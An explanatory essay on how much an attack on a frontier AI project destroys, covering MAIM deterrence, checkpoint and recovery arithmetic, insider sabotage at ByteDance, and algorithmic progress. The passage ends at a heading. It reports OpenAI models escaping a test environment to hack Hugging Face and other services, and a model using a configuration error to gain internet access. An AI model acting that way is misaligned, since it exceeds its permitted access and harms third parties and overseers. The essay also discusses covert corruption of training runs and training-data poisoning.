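# How much an attack on an AI project destroys when knowledge and talent survive

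## What an attack on an AI project can destroy, and how to measure the loss

A frontier AI project is an effort by a company or government to build an AI model more capable than any in existence. It needs chips, data, software and skilled people, and a cyber or physical attack will usually reach some of these and miss others. A project that loses its largest computation may still have the staff who designed it, the data that went into it and earlier models to build on. Measuring the loss therefore requires counting the damage, estimating how fast the project can repair it with what survives, and estimating what competitors will do in the meantime.

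The matter acquired practical weight in 2025, when Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no major power would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project first, and a shared understanding of this could keep both sides from an all-out bid for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. They named the resulting deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its measures form a ladder that starts with covert interference and passes through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on facilities. At the top, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), stand broader hostilities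 that threaten things unconnected with AI. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an international halt to frontier AI development.)

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on preemption, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. A state disrupts a rival's AI project because it fears what the project will become, so how well the threat deters depends on how much the attack would disrupt. Deterrence scholars distinguish denial, which persuades an adversary that an action will fail, from punishment, which threatens more harm than the action is worth, even if it succeeds. Sabotage of an AI project is a form of denial, and MIRI objects that it would probably delay the rival without stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off destabilising projects "for some years",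 until states can build a verifiable arrangement. Does an attack deny the rival a capability or only postpone it, and when is postponing it enough?

### What a project consists of

Developers build a leading model in stages, and each stage produces something that remains afterwards. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of simple processing units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strengths of the connections between those units. During pre-training, chips run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, using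 less compute but a good deal of labour. Acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces a model's weights. During the run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the training state that the run can resume from.

At any moment, a project has a training run in progress, checkpoints and finished weights from earlier models, compute (the chips and the processing they supply), data, algorithmic insights, and people. The insights are what researchers have learned about designing and training models. They raise algorithmic efficiency, which means the project needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. The people know these insights too, and they also have tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes with practice and that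 documents only partly convey. Outsiders cannot take a precise inventory of these assets because developers publish little about how they build their most advanced models.

Some of these assets are lost as time passes, while others accumulate. Chips have a finite throughput, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that processing power occupied by one user is unavailable to anyone else at that moment. If a cluster stands idle for an hour, or spends it on a run that turns out worthless, the project can't recover the computing or the calendar time. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for the next. They accumulate from one project to another, and copying them costs almost nothing. This makes published files hard to regulate, since deleting the original leaves the copies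 in place, but it also protects a project under attack, provided that someone has made copies and stored them separately. A very secretive project might keep few of them.

Nobody can copy an experienced engineer, but her knowledge does not wear out with use, and some of it is also in her colleagues' heads and in the code. Talent is also the hardest asset to value. Anyone with access can count chips, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes talent as difficult to quantify or even compare.

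These assets also depend on one another. More compute lets researchers run more experiments to test algorithmic ideas, so a project that loses chips learns more slowly, even if it keeps all its existing knowledge. The value of saved models has probably risen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used, and less from larger models alone. If so, a project that has lost its current training run can make more of its next advance by building on a model it already has. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that if a dangerous capability takes only a small amount of post-training on an existing model, rival states considering sabotage could find it very hard to see coming or to prevent.

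### What each kind of disruption reaches

Sabotage is a deliberate act meant to reduce a rival's progress, and disruption is the interruption or damage that results. A fire or power failure can cause the same disruption without sabotage, so accidents are useful evidence about recovery.

In the mildest case, the chips stop and later start again. The project loses calendar time, the processing that the idle chips would have done, and the run's progress since its last checkpoint. The data, the earlier models and people's understanding are unaffected.

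A corrupted training run keeps using chips but produces a worse model. The developer loses the training done since the last sound checkpoint, and that loss grows each day the corruption goes unnoticed. MIRI expects the loss to stay moderate, because developers watch a model's performance closely during pre-training, could plausibly notice the interference long before the end, and can return to the last good version. That argument covers only faults that show up in performance. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state that has tampered with a rival's model, or merely claims to have done so, might leave the rival unable to trust that model in sensitive military uses. The weights would then lose much of their value even though they survived.

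Destroying hardware removes compute, along with any data or weights stored only on the destroyed machines. The size of the loss depends on how much of the hardware the attack hits. MIRI doubts that an attacker would hit close to all of it, and cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11% of those it could have. One case involving a very different kind of machine is weak evidence for the share to expect in a data centre, but it does show that a technically successful attack can miss most of the equipment within its reach. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the victim can rebuild its data centres and move training to other sites, so the damage depends heavily on how long replacement takes.

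An AI project can lose staff to violence, arrest or departure without any damage to its hardware. Delaney lists attacks on leading researchers among the measures a state might take. He ranks them as more severe than cyberattacks and covert damage but less severe than missile strikes, and he thinks measures become much less likely as their severity rises. A project attacked in this way loses tacit knowledge and some of its capacity to produce more. How much it loses depends on what the remaining staff already know.

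How well any of this would work against a modern AI project is largely guesswork. Barnett and Scher list the effectiveness of sabotage among their open research questions. They also ask whether an attacker could keep it up, since each side would strengthen its defences and the supply of usable methods might run out.

### Three measures of loss

Wasted resources are the easiest loss to measure. They are the compute, money and labour that went into work the project must repeat or abandon, plus the cost of repairs. Chips and their output can be counted, so an accountant with access to the records could make a fair estimate of the compute wasted.

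Delay is how much later the project reaches a given capability than it would have without the attack. If the project would have reached it on date T₀ and actually reaches it on date T₁, the delay is T₁ − T₀. Nobody observes T₀, so any figure for the delay relies on a forecast of what would have happened without the attack.

The last measure is the change in the project's chance of winning. It equals the probability that the project comes out ahead of its rivals without the disruption, minus the probability that it does so with the disruption. A temporary setback can cause a lasting loss, meaning damage that time and rebuilding do not repair, for example if the project loses the contest while it is rebuilding.

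The computing time an attack wastes can differ from the delay it causes, as an invented example shows. A project plans a 90-day run on its whole cluster. On the last day, an attack destroys the run and all its checkpoints, but the chips, data, code and staff survive. The project has wasted 90 days of its cluster's output. The staff spend 10 days finding the cause. Because they know from the first attempt which settings work and have improved their methods since it began, the second run reaches the same capability in 60 days. The project reaches that capability on day 160 instead of day 90, a delay of 70 days.

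Suppose the first project to finish wins a prize, and the attack delays the project from day 90 to day 160. The project still wins by 295 days if its rival is due on day 455, but it loses if the rival is due on day 120, although the waste and delay are the same.

If nobody knows the rival's date, the effect is somewhere in between. The attack changes who wins only if the rival arrives after day 90 and before day 160, since an earlier rival would have won anyway and a later one still loses. The attack therefore lowers the project's chance of winning by the probability that the rival arrives in that window. If the rival is equally likely to arrive on any day between day 60 and day 410 (again an invented range), the window covers 70 of the 350 days, and the attack lowers the project's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, from about 91% to about 71%.

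A project can also shorten the delay by accepting a higher financial cost. When *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2024, most AI compute went to running models for users rather than to training. A developer in a hurry could therefore move chips from serving customers to repeating the training run.

The arithmetic above assumes that only being first matters and that sabotage uses none of the saboteur's resources. Contest models address the second assumption. Delaney disputes the first, arguing that the gap in capabilities is what matters and that there is no discrete threshold at which arriving a week early brings supremacy. A reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts this but adds that if progress accelerates, perhaps because AI systems take over AI research, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability, so a short delay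 could matter a great deal. The same reply counts the theft of weights as arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between states. Theft wastes none of the victim's compute and need not delay the victim, so its effect is on the chance of winning.

Delaney nonetheless measures attacks by delay when he puts numbers on MAIM. For simplicity, he casts the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, and he counts the attacks as effective if they set American AI development back by at least six months. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then act and cause such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%, which is a personal judgement about politics at least as much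 as technology, not an estimate of how much an attack would destroy. The first two figures give a 42% chance of attacks that cause a delay of at least six months, and the drop to 25% comes entirely from doubt about how the United States would respond. Wildeford and Delaney put China roughly six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month delay would erase about all of that lead, but only a quarter of a two-year lead.

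## What is lost when a training run is stopped or corrupted

Large training runs break down every few hours without anyone attacking them. Memory chips fail, cables come loose and software crashes, so developers have had to get good at restarting them. Their records of these failures are probably the best public evidence of what an attacker would achieve by stopping a run. The records are a weaker guide to deliberate corruption, because a saboteur would try to avoid detection.

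### Saving and resuming a run

Developers train large models on thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units) working at once. Each group of GPUs processes its own share of the data and calculates a gradient, which is a proposed correction to the weights. The groups then combine their gradients, update the weights and go on to the next step. In the usual synchronous design, no group can start a step until all have finished the previous one, so a single failed GPU can halt the whole run.

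A checkpoint holds the model's weights and the optimizer state, which is a running record of recent corrections to the weights. Both are needed to resume the run exactly as before. Together these files often total terabytes.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese owner of TikTok recovers from a failure during training. Monitoring software detects the fault, and engineers or diagnostic tools find the machine responsible. The scheduler brings in a replacement, software rebuilds the working environment, and the machines load the latest checkpoint. The cluster then repeats the training it had done since that checkpoint. If the fault produces a clear error message, detecting it takes about a minute and finding the machine takes 2 to 15 minutes. With conventional methods, the rest of the recovery often takes more than 10 minutes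 on about 10,000 GPUs.

How much work the cluster must repeat depends on how often it saves. Frequent saves interrupt training, while rare ones put more work at risk. Let F be the average time between failures, T the interval between saves, S the time that training stands still for each save, and R the time to restart. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, write the time lost for each failure as:

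lost time = (F/T) × S + T/2 + R

Between one failure and the next, the project saves F/T times, at a cost of S each time. When the failure comes, it loses on average half an interval of work. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that this average of one half holds whatever the statistical distribution of failures. A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, which happens when −FS/T² + 1/2 = 0, or:

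T = √(2 × S × F)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule. John Young published the formula in 1974, and John Daly later refined it to account for recovery time.

If a save takes one minute and a failure occurs every 180 minutes, the best interval between saves is √360, or about 19 minutes. A failure then destroys about 10 minutes of work on average, plus the time to restart, and 19 minutes of work at worst, if the run stops just before a save. Saving takes nearly 10 minutes between failures, so lost work and saving together take up about a tenth of the project's time.

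Developers can lose less work than this because most of the saving now happens in the background. Saxena and colleagues put the pause in training at a few seconds. With a one-second pause, the best interval between saves in the same example falls to about two and a half minutes, and a failure destroys little more than one minute of work. The system that Wan and colleagues built saves after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%.

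### How often runs fail and how much time they keep

When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report by the infrastructure company Lablup, describes that run and also reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, about one every three days. Failures become more frequent as clusters grow because each added chip is another that can stop the run.

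More frequent failures need not reduce useful training time by much. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day if each server holds eight GPUs. ByteDance reached up to 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, and the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives 99% for a cluster of thousands. Developers report these figures about their own systems, and those with poor results have less reason to publish. But the agreement between the figures suggests that a well-run project can have several visible stops a day and lose only a few per cent of its training time.

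Restarting the whole cluster after each failure becomes impractical at larger scales. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart takes up to 10 of those minutes, which leaves 8 for training, or 44% of the time. They instead divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own replica of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. In their tests on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. A very large project therefore has less time to spare for interruptions than a medium-sized one, but it also needs automatic recovery to function at all.

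Brief, visible interruptions are a poor way to slow a rival. If an attacker caused ten extra stops in a 90-day run, and each lost 10 minutes of work and took 10 minutes to restart, the project would lose a little over three hours. At Lablup, however, automatic recovery typically tried again after 11 minutes, but only 4 of 12 series of attempts succeeded. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Ten stops at the slower rate would still delay the run by less than a day and a half.

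Accidents are an imperfect guide to attacks, however. Wan and colleagues keep only four spare machines ready for a job on 1,024, because failures usually strike one machine at a time. An attack that disabled hundreds of machines together would exhaust those spares at once, and recovery would then depend on the supply of new hardware. An attacker can also strike again. MIRI's essay on MAIM reports that players representing the United States and China in tabletop exercises commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, but both sides kept advancing, only more slowly. The essay acknowledges that the sample is small, and the players' assumptions about damage shaped the outcome, but sabotage had not yet halted development in any of the games observed.

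### Detection time and backups

Whenever a training run is disrupted, the developer loses the training done between the last usable checkpoint and the moment the run stops. A checkpoint is usable if it has survived and does not contain the damage. The total delay also includes the time needed to diagnose the problem and restart. The following cases apply this to a hypothetical 90-day run that saves a checkpoint every 19 minutes.

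| What happens | Last usable checkpoint | Training lost |
|---|---|---|
| The run stops visibly on day 60 | At most 19 minutes old | About 10 minutes |
| Corruption begins on day 60 and the developer finds it on day 70 | Day 60 | 10 days |
| The same corruption occurs, but the project has kept only the past week's checkpoints | None | 70 days |
| An attack destroys every copy on day 90 | None | 90 days |

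When corruption is discovered late, the interval between saves hardly matters. The project writes about 760 checkpoints during the ten days, all of them damaged, and saving every minute would only have produced more bad copies. Keeping older checkpoints does help. Storing every checkpoint of several terabytes would be expensive, but a project could keep one a day from earlier weeks and lose at most one extra day of training by returning to the last clean one. Saxena and colleagues also conclude that a project needs more than one saved state, even when it detects errors quickly, because an error that surfaces during a save can spoil the newest one.

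The developer must also work out when the corruption began. If they can tell only that it started sometime after day 50, the safe choice is to return to day 50 and lose 20 days, even though the checkpoint from day 59 may be good. MIRI's argument that developers can revert to the last good version holds only if they can identify that version.

The nearest evidence on how long corruption stays hidden comes from silent data corruption in ordinary operation, in which a chip returns wrong results without an error message. At Meta, numerical faults of this general kind interrupted the job on 32,000 GPUs 37 times. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and Salpekar and colleagues report that the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case the visible trace was a sudden jump in 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of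 stress testing to find the faulty machines, and NVIDIA's standard diagnostic tool detected only about 70% of faults there.

Wan and colleagues explain that a corrupted gradient from a single machine can affect the whole model because the machines combine their gradients at each step. Neural networks tolerate many small errors, which makes such faults hard to notice but also limits the harm, since an error too small to show in the model's performance may be too small to matter. The Meta and ByteDance figures mostly measure how long engineers took to find the source after they noticed a problem, so the corruption may have lasted longer. An attacker trying to avoid detection could presumably prolong it further.

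Having many backups helps only if some of them survive the event that destroys the original. ByteDance's system keeps its most recent checkpoints in the memory and on the disks of other machines in the cluster, which is very fast and works well when one machine breaks. If the whole cluster were lost, those checkpoints would be lost too, so a project also needs copies at another site, under separate control.

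Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports on a criminal case in Beijing in which an engineer ran a deletion command on a company's shared server in September 2024. Administrators noticed only 17 hours later, by which time the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including training material that its AI games department had gathered over years and models it had developed itself. Development stopped while staff worked to restore the data. The court ordered the engineer to pay 204,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for the company's financial losses. That sum doesn't show how many weeks of work the department lost, and for a company in a race, the delay could be the larger part of the damage.

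### When surviving files carry the damage

Going back to an earlier checkpoint works only if the damage began during the run. If the training data contained harmful material when the run started, every checkpoint may reflect it. Retraining will reproduce the problem until someone finds and removes that material.

Contamination can also pass from one model to the next. Developers often make a new version by continuing to train existing weights, and they use existing models to write, select or grade training data for later ones. A fault in an early model can therefore reach later models whose own training runs had no problems. Keeping many copies protects a project against deletion, but it also gives staff more files to check after contamination. If they have good records of which data and weights went into each model, they can discard what was affected and keep the rest, but without those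 records they have to treat everything as suspect.

A larger dataset does not necessarily dilute the effect of contaminated data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research in which the number of contaminated samples that could corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant regardless of the training set's size. The article describes a model of national AI power by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. They left data contamination for later work, so the finding comes with no estimate of how much capability a project would lose or for how long.

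A surviving checkpoint can set a project back if it is contaminated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reusing an old checkpoint saves 60 days of training if it is sound, but wastes 100 days of work if it is contaminated, because the project discovers the problem only after building on it for that long. If p is the probability of contamination, reuse saves 60 × (1 − p) days on average and wastes 100 × p days. The two are equal when p is 37.5%. Above that level the project does better to start again, even though a checkpoint with a 40% chance of contamination is still more likely to be sound than not. If the contamination would stay hidden for 300 days, the threshold falls to about 17%. It falls further if a contaminated model could do harm in use before anyone noticed.

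This supports Delaney's suggestion that a state might gain just by claiming to have tampered with a rival's model. A believable claim raises p, and a developer who cannot disprove it may abandon a good model. The loss then depends on how quickly the developer can verify its files.

### The ByteDance intern

The size of the damage is disputed even in the best-known case of an insider interfering with AI training, which happened at ByteDance. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media alleged that an intern had disrupted training on a cluster of more than 8,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, South China Morning Post), but it called the reports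 of losses exaggerated. It specifically denied damage of more than $10 million and said that its large language models were unaffected, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*.

ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said the intern tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It said the damage was confined to a research project in the team that develops advertising technology. The court found a breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and forfeit his wages, according to ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg report of October 2026. He told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and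 admitted that this was wrong.

The figures range from about $75,000 to tens of millions of dollars, and none of them comes from a published count of wasted computing. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 8,000 GPUs cost $16,000 an hour. A loss of $10 million would then equal 26 days of the entire cluster's output, a large share of the two months in question. ByteDance's claim of $1.1 million would equal about three days, and the court's award less than five hours. The award settles what the intern owed under his contract, so it may be well below what the company lost. The highest figures rest on anonymous posts that the company has denied. The evidence is thin, but it fits a loss of hours or days of a large cluster's work better than a loss of several weeks.

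UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* repeats a press report that training results at ByteDance rose and fell unpredictably and that an internal engineering team could not find the cause. ByteDance has not confirmed this. If it is true, the researchers saw early on that something was wrong but did not know that someone was interfering. That is plausible, because research experiments often fail for innocent reasons. A team that does not know about the sabotage may also give up a good idea because a sabotaged experiment seemed to refute it, and backups cannot recover the findings it would have made by continuing.

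### What OpenAI's pauses cost

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI chose to pause part of its training. Its models had broken out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed.

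Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, while the largest planned run was held until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. The company attributed "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the new security work but gave no figure for either.

Another pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), dates the restart to 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying this was 11 days after the pause began.

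These pauses give a lower bound on the damage from an attack that stops the same work for the same length of time. OpenAI kept its chips, weights, data and staff. It could choose which work to stop and in what order to resume it, and it gave priority to safety research. It could also keep using its computers for smaller experiments. The victim of an attack would lose the same training time and also have to repair equipment, repeat the work done since its last sound checkpoint, search its files for tampering and expect another attempt. The bound does not apply to smaller attacks, since halting a single run for 20 minutes does less damage than a two-week pause.

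Security work determined when OpenAI resumed, so the two-week pause doesn't measure how fast a damaged project recovers. The pause also may not equal the delay to OpenAI's next model, which could have been shorter if the smaller experiments taught researchers something useful, or longer if that model depended on the large run that waited until 28 August.

Some losses continue after training resumes. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during training and testing, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% more computing power on top of what the monitored inference (the running of models) uses. A project that tightened its security after an attack could face a similar burden, leaving less computing power for research for as long as it kept the new controls.

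## Why algorithmic knowledge and data make the second attempt cheaper

A project that loses a training run and all its checkpoints has to train the model again from the beginning, but its researchers already know how to do it. Before the first attempt, they settled on a design, tried it on small models, prepared the data and dropped ideas that did not work. Much of what they learned is recorded in code, logs and data files that an attack on the training cluster may not reach. How much this saves depends on how much of the original effort went into working out how to train the model, and on how far training methods have improved since the run began.

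### What the project still knows

The recipe usually survives. It consists of the model's architecture (how its units are arranged and connected) and its training settings. One setting, the learning rate, controls how far each update moves the weights, and a poor choice can make a good architecture perform badly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 by training small models with them. They first had to try a range of learning rates at five combinations of model size and amount of data. A project that still has its settings can skip that search.

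Developers also keep their scaling measurements after an attack. They train a series of small models, plot performance against compute, and extend the curve to predict how a much larger model will perform. The same measurements tell them how to divide compute between a bigger network and more data. An influential 2020 analysis recommended too little data, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the correction cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023's models, if developers had been following the older advice. The correction is a published rule that network size and data should grow in equal proportion, so it would survive an attack on a data centre.

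A data mixture records which sources went into the training data, in what proportions and after what filtering. For reinforcement learning, developers also need training environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to score the model's attempts. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, writes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. A project that has kept a copy of its data elsewhere doesn't have to pay for it again.

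Knowing what failed is also valuable. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small models but disappoint in large ones. Finding out which ones disappoint takes large experiments, and a list of rejected ideas saves the project from repeating those experiments. The lost run adds to this knowledge. Patel and Han point out that as models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. If an attack ends a run on day 60, the staff already have 60 days of evidence about whether the design works at full size, and they keep it if the logs survive.

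Some of this knowledge is public, so even a project that lost all its files would have published work to rebuild from. In every year that Patel and Han studied, someone published an open recipe and a public dataset. The research institute Ai2 also published the best settings for small versions of its OLMo-2 model. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, document the architecture and training curve behind every record. But the largest developers keep most of their recipes and environments in internal files. Records of failed experiments probably have the fewest copies, since published recipes list the changes that worked, and some rejected ideas may survive only in a researcher's memory.

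### How developers divide their compute

Most of developers' spending on research compute goes into finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including about 9.6% on the final training runs for the models it released. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies with budgets of $141 million and $216 million respectively. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training data that models generate), unreleased models and other research.

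These are rough estimates. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. It then estimated the cost of each released model's final run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures multiply to about $130 million and the high ones to about $1.2 billion. The actual cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but even the higher figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion.

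MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so their totals are more reliable, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate what the final runs cost. One MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of the company's spending falls to about 12%. They also caution that they measured spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the money. The figures are also becoming dated. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and it may divide that sum differently.

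Suppose a project spends 100 units on research compute, 10 of them on the final run, and an attack destroys that run on its last day. Repeating it at the original price costs another 10 units, which raises the total by a tenth. A large part of the other 90 units bought results that the project can use again, though some went on failed jobs, idle chips and data that the attack might also destroy.

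Losing a tenth of the compute budget could still delay the release by three to five months if the project has to repeat a final run of 90 to 165 days, the length Epoch AI assumes for GPT-4.5. The project can shorten the delay by taking chips away from experiments, but this leaves fewer chips for developing the next model. If the first attempt used a third of the project's chips and the second uses two thirds, the repeat might take about half as long, provided that the training divides well across the extra machines.

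Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works from the leading company could reproduce its results for a fraction of the original cost. A project repeating its own run is even better placed, because it has the exact recipe, while a competitor has to rely on publications, rumours and guesses from the finished model's behaviour. If followers save this much, they should need fewer experiments and devote a larger share of their spending to final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence from three companies is inconclusive.

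### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

Training methods improve while the project recovers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper led by Ho, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 3 a year, so the compute needed halves roughly every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about 4 a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

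Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and related it to training compute as follows:

C = k × log F + b

Here C is a model's capability and F is its training compute, while k measures how much capability rises with compute and b measures how good the training methods are. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family share a recipe and differ in size, so the differences in their scores should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

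The estimated gain from better methods is very sensitive to k. Using the LLaMA 2 models gives a 4x gain per year, while using the LLaMA 3.1 models gives 20x, because the latter attribute less of the growth in capability to compute and therefore more to better methods. With statistical error included, the range is 1x to 50x per year. Ho and colleagues suspect that the LLaMA 3.1 figure is too high but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to about 9x per year.

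Measuring how quickly followers catch up gives higher figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given score. The models it counts include some that look very efficient because they learned from the output of stronger ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay considers 60× too high, but also considers 3× too low because estimates based on pre-training leave out post-training and learning from stronger models.

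Experiments on small models give much lower figures. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, which holds the data and the model's size constant, and found a gain of about 1.6 times a year. Patel and Han found almost the same rate at small scale when they let both recipes and data improve. Better data contributed a factor of 12 in their experiment between 2019 and 2025, and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Gundlach doubts that the data themselves explain so much, and thinks developers mostly learned to use data better, for instance by no longer training on the same text many times. A project under attack benefits either way, because it can copy both a better dataset and a better way of using one.

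Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from one day to the next.

### Repeating a 90-day run

Suppose a project loses a 90-day run and begins it again on the same cluster six months after the first attempt started. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the repeat needs less compute by a factor of √g, because half a year has passed:

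length of the repeat = 90 / √g days

| Gain per year | Source of the estimate | Length of the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach (small models, fixed data) | 71 days |
| 3 times | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 52 days |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 37 days |
| 10 times | Epoch AI (Ho's personal guess) | 28 days |
| 60 times | MIRI (catching up) | 12 days |

The formula assumes that halving the computation halves the time. Gundlach's study of the speedrun supports this. Almost all of the speedup came from doing less computation, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. Reinforcement learning may behave differently, because it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does.

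A faster second run makes up for only part of any delay an attacker imposes. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a project that waits about 182 days saves 38 days on the run and finishes around day 234 instead of day 90. At sixfold a year, it saves 53 days. If the project had been able to restart on day 90, three months of improvements at the threefold rate would have cut the second run to 68 days, and it would have finished on day 158. When efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, each day of waiting shortens a 90-day run by 90 × ln(g)/365 days, which is about a quarter of a day at threefold and less than half a day at sixfold. Waiting would save as much time as it takes only if efficiency improved about 58-fold a year, so a project that can restart should do so at once.

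A well-documented reproduction of an older model is a reason for caution about the faster rates. Training GPT-2 XL cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware, which a project restarting on its old cluster would not have. The remaining cost reduction is a factor of about 7 over five years, or roughly 1.5 per year. Gundlach warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, and GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards.

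OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Yet Ho and colleagues rate GPT-5 as far more capable, by about as much as the best models improve in a year. A company can evidently train a better model with less compute than its largest run used, though OpenAI also had that larger run to learn from.

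### Where the example is too generous

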